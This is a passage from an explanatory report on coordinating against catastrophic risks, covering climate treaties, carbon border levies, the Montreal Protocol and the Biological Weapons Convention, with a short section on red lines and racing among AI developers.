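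States face several difficulties that the students did not. The ten players were equally rich and equally exposed to the loss, whereas countries differ in both and argue about who should pay. A 2011 experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, made three players in each group of six poorer than the rest by forcing them to contribute the maximum in the first three rounds, while the other three paid nothing. When players could not exchange pledges, the rich kept giving much less than the poor. When they could, the rich signalled that they would make up for the imbalance, and many more groups avoided catastrophe. All the players knew the threshold, however, so the experiment does not show that pledges would help an unequal group that didn't know it.

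The students also didn't have to answer to anyone for their choices, whereas a head of government has to get an agreement past a parliament, powerful industries and voters who may resent paying more than other countries do. That leader may lose office before the agreement takes effect. Students risking €15 may be more generous than ministers risking a large share of national income. And the students all accepted the same odds, which they could see on the spinning wheel, while states dispute how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would harm them.

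Unlike the students, however, states meet repeatedly, as the players in the Australian experiment did, and can punish each other. In the 100–200 game, withholding an expensive chip gained a player €0.95 and cost €0.15 in added risk, so a penalty of just over €0.80 for each missing chip would have made full cooperation an equilibrium again. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that the threat of climate catastrophe is too vague to deter countries, so countries should threaten each other with penalties, such as the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer.

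The collapse in the 100–200 game is thus better evidence of how states will act under voluntary pledges backed only by fear of the catastrophe than of how they will act under treaties in general. The Copenhagen Accord and much of the Paris Agreement rely on such pledges.

### Red lines for AI

Barrett and Dannenberg think their results apply wherever people must avoid a dangerous threshold, and mention space debris, antibiotic resistance and the collapse of fish stocks. They do not discuss AI, so applying the results to AI is an inference, and less secure than applying them to the climate.

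Governments and companies have begun to set thresholds for AI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI safety, and 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies have since published frameworks naming capabilities that would require them to improve security or pause deployment. A separate campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, calls for clear and verifiable limits on risks that everyone finds unacceptable. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the existing thresholds are largely qualitative or describe what a model can do. They do not establish how likely a catastrophe becomes once a model crosses them.

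More precise definitions may not solve this. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed on whether red lines would work for AI systems that do AI research on their own. They also described a "specification problem": the more precisely someone defines a red line, such as by a score on a particular test, the less it corresponds to the danger it is meant to mark. Some worried that a line drawn too early would hold back useful development.

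With a test score, everyone can know precisely whether a developer has crossed the agreed line, but nobody knows whether the catastrophe begins just beyond it, far beyond it or nowhere. A developer that goes slightly over the line is certain to get a more capable model and adds an unknown, perhaps small, amount to the risk. In the experiment, players in that position broke their pledges. If developers do the same, a precise red line will restrain them only if somebody penalises those who cross it.

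Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also applies Barrett and Dannenberg's work to AI developers. He writes that uncertainty about a catastrophe's consequences makes cooperation collapse too, but their 2012 experiment contradicts this. He proposes a public registry where developers, governments and others would state in advance what they would do in a given emergency. Disclosure alone may not be enough, since players in the experiments could see every pledge and broke them anyway. He also proposes that participants could post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act as promised, which looks more promising on this evidence.

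AI also differs from the chip game in how a group reaches the threshold. Chips add up, so one player can make up for another's shortfall. If the danger comes from the most capable system, a single developer can cross the threshold even if all the others hold back. But some people believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and a loss that large would push the dividing line far out. Even a very uncertain threshold could then give developers who share that belief a reason to cooperate, though it would do little to restrain a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary.

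Knowing the threshold would not guarantee restraint either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that always know how capable a system can be before it becomes dangerous. Safety research raises this limit at a steady pace, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading system moves further above it. When that risk is low enough, the companies race past the limit because the extra profit outweighs the added danger for them. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

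## What has held back agreement on fossil fuels?

Governments have negotiated over greenhouse gases since the early 1990s, trying binding targets and then voluntary pledges, but global emissions are higher than when they started. One explanation is that each country leaves the cost of cutting emissions to others, in which case an agreement needs penalties for countries that stay out. Another is that the main obstacle lies inside countries, where people who own or work in mines, oil fields and power stations resist policies that would put them out of business or out of work. Governments would then have to defeat or compensate these opponents, and penalties on other countries may not address this opposition.

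### From binding targets to voluntary pledges

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding limits that would bring their emissions about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, in 2008–2012. Each had its own target, such as a cut of 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Canada. A country could meet its target partly by buying permits from another that had emitted less than its limit, or by paying for projects to reduce emissions in developing countries, which had no limits.

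The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was weak. A country that exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes had to make up 13 million in the next period. But governments had yet to negotiate the limits for that period, so a country facing the penalty could hold out for a looser limit, refuse a new one or leave. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011, and its environment minister said staying in would have cost about C$14 billion. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Japan and Russia remained members but took on no targets after 2012.

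*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that fully took part met their targets, nine of them only by using credits from abroad. This record overstates the treaty's effect, because industry in Eastern Europe had collapsed in the early 1990s, before the treaty existed, and the countries whose emissions were growing fastest had no limits.

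The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country and lets each choose its own pledge. Members must submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet their pledges. A committee can advise a country that falls behind but cannot punish it. The negotiators hoped that regular public comparison would push countries to promise more each time.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. According to KJZZ's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026), the Trump administration is also working to withdraw from all UN climate work, arguing that the international system unfairly burdens Americans.

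Members of the Paris Agreement aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares their pledges with the cuts these goals require. Its 2026 report concludes that warming will pass 1.5°C, at least temporarily. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), even the pathway with the smallest overshoot would require emissions to fall 18% below 2025 levels by 2030 and 45% by 2035, but current pledges would cut them by only 5–8% and 11–15%. Emissions in 2025 were roughly the same as in 2024, at about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

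UNEP's projections of warming by 2100 fell in 2025 and then rose part of the way back, according to figures in the abstract of the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

| UNEP report | If current policies continue | If countries fulfil their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
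| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

A change in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. UNEP attributes the setback in 2026 to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). If countries also met their longer-term net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C.

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels may be close to a peak. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, expects them to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, though Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. The researchers attribute the decline to solar and wind power, but also to the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. Emissions from deforestation, peat fires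 and other changes in land use more than cancel the decline, so total carbon dioxide emissions are likely to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. At that rate, the world will emit the 150 billion tonnes left in the carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C in less than four years, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions has at least slowed, to 0.3% a year over the past decade from 1.7% a year in the decade before.

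### The case for free-riding

Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, and a country bears a tenth of it. If the country considers only its own interests, it will make the cuts that cost less than $10 a tonne. It will not make those that cost between $10 and $100, even though the world would gain from them overall. Most countries bear much less than a tenth of the damage, and one that bears a hundredth will make only the cuts that cost less than $1 a tonne.

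A country that acts alone risks losing industry. If its steelmakers have to pay for their emissions and foreign ones don't, some production and its emissions will move abroad, which economists call carbon leakage. Oil markets cause leakage too, because when some countries burn less, the price falls and others burn more. The EU worried enough about leakage to give its steel and cement makers most of their emission permits free for years.

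American politicians have used this reasoning openly. In July 1997, months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that set limits for rich countries without also committing developing ones. In 2001, President George W. Bush objected that Kyoto exempted 80% of the world, including China and India. Later events partly supported this objection. China now produces 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, and a treaty that did not limit its emissions could not have stabilised the climate even if every member had complied.

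Free-riding also explains the choice between the two treaties. Kyoto's binding limits drove out countries that found them expensive. Nearly every country joined Paris because each could decide how much to offer, but the offers add up to at most about a third of the emissions cut needed by 2035.

### A tariff on countries that stay outside

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus proposed addressing this problem with a climate club, a group of countries that cut emissions together and put tariffs on countries outside the group. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can introduce through a tax or a market in permits. They charge the same percentage tariff on all goods from outsiders, regardless of how much pollution making the goods causes. Staying out therefore costs a country money immediately, however small its own share of climate damage.

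A country gains by joining if the tariff would cost it more than the emission cuts. Suppose a carbon price of $25 a tonne costs a country $2 billion a year, and each percentage point of tariff costs it $1 billion in trade. Ignoring its small share of the climate benefit, it will join if the tariff is above 2%. At a carbon price of $50, it has to cut about twice as many tonnes at about twice the average cost, so the cost of joining rises to about $8 billion and the tariff needed rises to about 8%. At $100, the tariff would have to be about 32%.

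Nordhaus simulated whether 15 countries and regions would join a climate club, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club held together. At carbon prices up to $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $50 a higher tariff was needed, and at $100 even a 10% tariff was too low to sustain a broad club.

Tariffs are also a more believable threat than burning more coal in retaliation. A moderate tariff can benefit the countries that impose it, because it raises revenue and foreign sellers may cut their prices to keep customers. But Nordhaus assumes that countries outside his scheme do not respond with tariffs of their own. This looks doubtful when the United States, the world's largest importer, is one of those countries and uses tariffs freely. The scheme would also require changes to international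 trade law, as Nordhaus recognises.

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is related, though much narrower. It covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Until the end of 2025, importers only had to report the emissions from making these goods. Since January 2026 they have owed a charge on those emissions, based on the price of permits in the EU's carbon market and reduced by any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. Goods from Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are exempt because these countries belong to the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it, which makes them rather like members of a club.

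The EU's carbon charge on imports is still small for efficient producers, because the EU is phasing it in as it withdraws free emission permits from its own industry. For 2026, importers pay for only 2.5% of emissions up to each product's benchmark, but for all emissions above it. If the benchmark for a tonne of steel were 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the permit price were €75, steel that just met the benchmark would incur a charge of about €2.60 a tonne in 2026 and €105 from 2034, when the phase-in ends. Steel from a plant that emits 2 tonnes per tonne of steel would incur about €48 in 2026.

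No importer has to buy certificates for 2026 until February 2027, so it is too early to measure the levy's effect on trade or emissions. Its influence on policy is easier to see. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, and Britain plans a similar border levy from 2027. These governments also had other reasons to act. Russia has challenged the levy at the World Trade Organization, and India has protested against it.

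The EU levy puts much less pressure on other countries to join a club than Nordhaus's tariff would, because it applies only to what a country sells to the EU in a few industries. A large steelmaking country can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Nordhaus rejected carbon-based duties as the basis of a club partly because most of a country's emissions come from goods and services that it never exports. The levy does protect European industry from leakage, which makes it easier for the EU to raise its own carbon price.

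### A fight inside each country

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger reject the diagnosis behind these schemes in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They argue that if fear of free-riding shaped climate policy, governments would insist on monitoring and punishment before they acted, make their own efforts conditional on those of others, and defect in response if a major country defected.

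Aklin and Mildenberger find little sign of free-riding. The EU, Japan and Canada all ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, even though Bush had rejected it for the United States, then the country with the highest emissions. The EU opened its carbon market in 2005. Governments have introduced climate policies whether or not there was a treaty that could restrain free-riders, and regardless of what other countries were doing.

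The American withdrawal from Kyoto gave Japan, Canada and Russia more bargaining power, because the treaty could not easily enter into force without them. In 2001 they used it to obtain more generous credits for their forests, which weakened their commitments in practice. But they were using their leverage in a negotiation, not abandoning restraint because the United States had.

Aklin and Mildenberger attribute the lack of agreement to conflict between the winners and losers from climate policy within each country, rather than to free-riding. Suppose a policy would cost ten coal companies 3 each and bring the rest of the country a total benefit of 50. The country would gain 20 overall, so a government pursuing only the national interest would adopt the policy even if no other country acted. But each company would lose 3, so it will pay for lobbyists to oppose the policy, while the benefit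 is divided among millions of residents, who each gain so little that few will campaign for it. Olson's theory of collective action applies here too, because the residents are a large group that fails to organise.

If this account is right, a country's climate policy should change when its government does, as happened in Australia. The conservative government refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, but Labor ratified it on taking office in December 2007. Labor introduced a carbon price in 2012, and the conservatives repealed it in 2014 after winning the next election. The election results explain these reversals much better than anything other countries did over those years.

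### People with something to lose

The conflict is hard to settle because some people could lose everything. In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2020), Colgan, Green and Hale divide asset owners into two broad groups: those who own things that cause climate change, such as oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms, and those who own things it threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. They also count people's jobs and skills as assets, so a coal miner belongs to the first group along with the mine's shareholders.

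Owners of fossil fuel assets and owners of assets threatened by climate change can each protect what they have only at the other group's expense. Higher emissions reduce the value of a beach house, while strict limits on emissions reduce the value of an oil field, possibly to nothing. Colgan, Green and Hale call this "existential politics" because an entire industry or way of life is at stake. Many owners fall between the two groups, and some people can move out of fossil fuels more easily than others. A bank can sell its oil shares and buy others, but Saudi Arabia cannot easily leave the oil business without a heavy loss, and a miner may struggle to find equally good work.

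An industry's political power depends partly on the value of its assets. A government that weakens the coal industry this year will therefore face a weaker coal lobby next year, while a government that lets the industry expand will face a stronger one. As a result, two countries that start with similar policies can end up with very different ones.

The theory also distinguishes obstruction from free-riding. A free-rider would like other countries to cut emissions while it does nothing, so it has no reason to discourage them. An oil exporter would prefer that nobody cut emissions, because every cut reduces demand for its main product. Colgan, Green and Hale cite Saudi Arabia's efforts to undermine the UN scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C as an example of obstruction.

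Oil companies have behaved similarly. According to Colgan, Green and Hale, the five largest private ones, BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron and Total, together spent more than $200 million a year on lobbying over climate policy. At least one of them, ExxonMobil, had good information about the danger. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compared forecasts made by the company's scientists between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, about as good as those of independent scientists.

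Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared ExxonMobil's documents on climate change with the paid articles it placed in the *New York Times*. About 80% of the internal documents and of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that people were causing climate change. Only 12% of the paid articles did, and 81% of them expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. It accuses the researchers of selecting statements to fit their conclusion, and points out that its scientists published their work openly.

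A wider industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, campaigned against Kyoto in the 1990s. In a 1995 draft paper, its own technical advisers found the sceptics' alternative theories of climate change unconvincing, but the coalition left that part out of the final version. According to notes prepared for an American diplomat who was to meet the group in 2001, the coalition had some influence on Bush's decision to reject the treaty.

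These records are strong evidence that the industry tried to obstruct climate policy, but weaker evidence of how much it succeeded. A diplomat's notes for a meeting with lobbyists may well overstate the lobbyists' influence to flatter them. Governments also did not depend on oil companies for climate science. They had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's first report in 1990, and two years later they agreed in the UN climate convention to prevent dangerous interference with the climate.

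Existing equipment makes the conflict last longer, because nearly all of it has owners who expect to keep earning or saving money with it. Tong and colleagues estimated in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (2019) that the power plants, factories, vehicles and boilers then in use would emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if they ran for their normal lifetimes. Fossil fuels have produced about 300 billion tonnes since 2018. Even if all of that had come from the equipment in the study, over 350 billion tonnes would remain, more than twice the budget for 1.5°C.

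### What can the evidence tell apart?

In *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (2023), Kennard and Schnakenberg argue against Aklin and Mildenberger that models of collective action do not imply the three predictions, so evidence against those predictions does not count against the models.

If a tonne of emissions does $100 of harm worldwide, a country that bears a tenth of the damage will make cuts that cost it up to $10 a tonne. If another country abandons its climate policy, each tonne still does the first country $10 of harm, so it makes the same cuts as before and has no reason to retaliate or to monitor other countries. If the extra warming raises the harm from each further tonne to $120 for the world and $12 for this country, it will even cut slightly more.

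The basic theory of free-riding predicts that countries will make too little effort. Retaliation is part of a different model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and even in that model countries may settle into an equilibrium without threats. The response to the American withdrawal from Kyoto is evidence that states were not enforcing cooperation through reciprocity, but it does not show that they were doing enough.

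Kennard and Schnakenberg's reply is less effective against Aklin and Mildenberger's second argument, that the two theories often predict the same behaviour. A government might do little because most of the benefit would go to foreigners, or because coal companies have captured the government, so inaction alone doesn't show which theory is right. If the theory of free-riding is compatible with a country retaliating against another's defection, ignoring it or making a greater effort, the country's reaction can hardly confirm the theory either.

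The amount of effort is a better test, and pure self-interest explains it poorly in some countries. Sweden has less than 1% of the world economy but a standard carbon tax of well over $100 a tonne of carbon dioxide. If Sweden bore 1% of the world's climate damage and cared only about that share, the tax would make sense only if each tonne did more than $10,000 of damage worldwide, far above standard estimates. Cleaner air or the need for revenue may justify some of the tax. Many Swedes may also care about people abroad, but an explanation that relies on what Swedish voters want is partly about domestic politics.

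Surveys give each side some support. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz asked people in the United States and 25 other countries how their government should respond to what other countries did. Few wanted it to cut emissions only if others did. But many favoured economic sanctions against polluters, especially those violating a treaty. Voters do not seem to reason like players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they might well support a climate club.

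In *Exploring the problem structure of policy making*, Aldal applied Aklin and Mildenberger's predictions to the five countries that strengthened their Paris pledges in 2022: Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. She analysed their statements at UN climate conferences and their domestic press releases, and found reasoning based on both collective action and conflict between domestic interests. Governments talked more about collective action when addressing other countries than when addressing their own citizens. The two democracies, Australia and Norway, referred to domestic conflict more often than the other three did.

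A study of five countries' public statements suggests caution about politicians who blame other countries, though it can't establish what drove the five countries' decisions. "Other countries aren't doing their share" is a respectable reason for inaction, so a government may give it when its real concern is an industry at home. Bush's objection to Kyoto may have been sincere, but it also served the interests of the companies that had lobbied him.

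The latest American withdrawal offers another test, though little time has passed. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70% of the combined increase among countries whose emissions grew. The other major economies reduced their emissions or at least slowed the growth, according to the Los Angeles Times. But they did not visibly make up for the United States. Mail & Guardian reports that the gap between pledges and policies narrowed mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge, with little overall progress elsewhere. This pattern is consistent with each country doing what suits it, for whatever mixture of reasons.

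The rise in American emissions was not entirely due to policy. The Global Carbon Budget links the increase in coal use to cold weather and expensive natural gas, and projects that American emissions will fall by 1.3% in 2026. The policy change will probably matter more over several years. UNEP, quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026), projects that emissions in 2030 will be almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than under the previous administration's policies.

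### Penalties abroad and bargains at home

People who see free-riding as the main problem favour reciprocal commitments, independent checks and penalties for countries that don't join. Those who see domestic conflict as the main problem would rather weaken or buy out opponents of climate policy, or build up industries that gain from it. For example, Germany's 2020 coal phase-out law set a 2038 deadline and provided about €4.35 billion for the owners of lignite mines and power stations, and up to €40 billion for coal-dependent regions.

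Paying the owners of a harmful asset may be the quickest way to end its use, but it rewards the people who profited from it. Owners may also hold out for a better offer if they expect one later. Colgan, Green and Hale compare fossil fuels with slavery, though only as an analogy, because slavery was another case in which changing laws destroyed the value of an asset. Britain's Parliament paid slave owners when it abolished slavery, while in the United States bargaining failed and the conflict led to civil war.

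Building up new industries is less painful, but their support may not be enough to protect the policies that help them grow. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean energy across the United States, including in many Republican districts, which gave local firms and workers a stake in keeping the law. Congress repealed most of its climate measures three years later. The new industries did not have enough political influence to prevent the repeal, perhaps because they had not had time to build it.

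The two kinds of remedy can reinforce each other. If a border levy makes high-emission steel harder to sell abroad, exporting steelmakers have a reason to support a carbon price at home, where their own government will at least keep the revenue. The international penalty works by changing the balance of interests inside the exporting country, but it can backfire if opponents of climate policy persuade voters that foreigners are bullying them.

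Free-riding and domestic conflict can both hold back the same country, and removing one will not remove the other. Even if the government in Nordhaus's $100 example bought off every coal company, its country would still lose by acting alone. And if all the other countries promised to do their part, the coal companies would still have as much to lose.

How much each of the two problems matters depends on the emissions cut. Where solar power is cheaper than coal, or closing a power station would clean up a city's air, a country gains by acting alone, and the resistance comes mainly from people within the country who would lose out. As clean energy gets cheaper, this becomes true of more cuts. China may be an example, since it accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles now avoid worldwide, and its manufacturers profit from selling the equipment.

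Removing carbon dioxide from the air costs money and gives the country that pays for it little beyond a small share of a cooler climate. UNEP estimates that bringing warming back to 1.5°C would require permanently removing about 320 billion tonnes this century. Excluding conventional methods such as planting trees, the world now removes less carbon dioxide in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

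## When have countries given up a dangerous technology?

Like fossil fuels, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer were useful and profitable, and they harmed every country regardless of who released them. Yet the world has phased out 99.5% of them, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to control these chemicals. Countries have shown less complete restraint with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and the genetic alteration of human embryos, and for different reasons in each case.

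### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were popular in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam because they aren't flammable or toxic. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that they circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting. Once they reach the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone again and again. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically each spring. When negotiators met in Montreal two years later, they still had no proof that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole.

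The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would still gain about $1.4 trillion if it made the same cuts alone, so on these figures it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that this purely domestic calculation largely explains why the American government supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected Kyoto, where the figures pointed the other way. Daniel Magraw, who replied to him, thinks Sunstein plays down important differences between the two problems, that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable, and that governments may have had other motives. The ozone estimate looks fragile because it counts deaths more than a century away,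 but it put the benefits of acting alone at about 65 times the cost, so the benefits would still exceed the cost even if the estimate were far too high.

Other governments were less keen. British and French manufacturers exported CFCs, and the European Community at first wanted little more than a cap on production capacity. The compromise required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to phase out CFCs completely by 1996, and developing countries to do so by 2010.

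The manufacturers' position helped. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, but began supporting international limits in 1986. DuPont expected to sell the replacements, which were harder to make and more expensive, so a ban on CFCs did not threaten the company as a whole. Few coal companies have been in that position. The substitutes were not ready in 1987, but the treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing them. Some users found that they needed no replacement chemical. Electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, for example, switched to water or to processes that left nothing to clean off.

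### How a trade ban changed the game

Countries with less to gain could still have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and let others protect the ozone layer. They could even have profited by taking over the production that members gave up. The Protocol therefore banned members from trading CFCs with non-members, and later from importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

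Suppose we add such a ban to the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint costs a country 3 and gives each country 2. Members refuse to trade with non-members, and losing this trade costs each side 2.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A stays out** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B joins, A gets 1 by joining and 0 by staying out, instead of the 2 it would have got before by staying out. If B stays out, A gets −3 by joining and 0 by staying out. Each country is now better off joining if the other joins, but not otherwise, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. Any trade loss above 1 has this effect.

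With more countries, there is a tipping point. In Nordhaus's example, each of ten countries can spend $100 to give all ten a benefit of $20. Suppose the countries that spend the money form a club and break their trade links with outsiders, and each broken link costs both countries $20. If six of the other nine have joined, a country loses $20 by joining and breaks even by staying out. If seven have joined, it gains $20 by joining and still breaks even by staying out. From that point, every remaining country does better by joining, and once all ten are in, each is $100 better off than if none had joined.

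No country wants to be among the first to join, though, since a country that joined alone would lose $260. So the negotiators wrote that the Protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A government could then ratify without risking being part of a small group that had cut off most of its own trade.

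*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reaches the same result in a general model, where linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game. The link removes the temptation to free-ride, but countries still have to trust that enough others will join. It also works only if members would carry out the threat to restrict trade. Members of the Montreal Protocol had a good reason to, because a trade ban stopped CFC production from moving abroad.

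Every country eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol, which makes the effect of its ban on trade with non-members hard to measure. Historians often cite the ban as a reason South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. For poorer countries, money probably mattered at least as much. China and India held out until the members agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply.

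Members later extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries are to cut their HFC consumption by 80% by 2047, which could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and that almost all members have met their initial targets.

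In November 2026, members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years. Of the new budget, $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the agreed sum covers roughly half of it.

### Secret CFCs and a slow recovery

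In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that someone was apparently making CFC-11 again despite the ban. The amount in the air was falling much more slowly than it should have been. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production.

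The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then sent investigators to Chinese foam manufacturers, many of which admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from an island in South Korea and another in Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories, shut down illegal plants and tightened controls. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level.

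The timing strongly suggests that exposure ended the violation. The treaty had no inspectors and imposed no penalty on China, but China had taken money from the fund to phase out these chemicals and had a reputation to protect. Still, the illegal production had gone on for about five years before anyone outside China noticed, and locating it depended on two measuring stations downwind.

The atmosphere also contains more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for, and the gap remains unexplained. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members asked for more scientific analysis at their November 2026 meeting but failed to agree on new monitoring stations or measures against illegal trade.

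The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last so long. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). News coverage such as The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) now puts the end of the Antarctic hole in the 2070s.

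The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, blames unusual winds and estimates that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 levels. A more lasting concern is that the Protocol permits these chemicals as raw materials for making other products, because negotiators expected little to leak and production to decline. But this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, according to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

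### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

In 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers saw little military use for the weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so a country that could afford better weapons had an interest in discouraging everyone from making biological ones.

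The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Its members, now nearly every country, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Convention has no inspectors and requires no proof of compliance. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it expanded its secret biological weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes set up in the early 1970s. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. In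 *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the site. By then, President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

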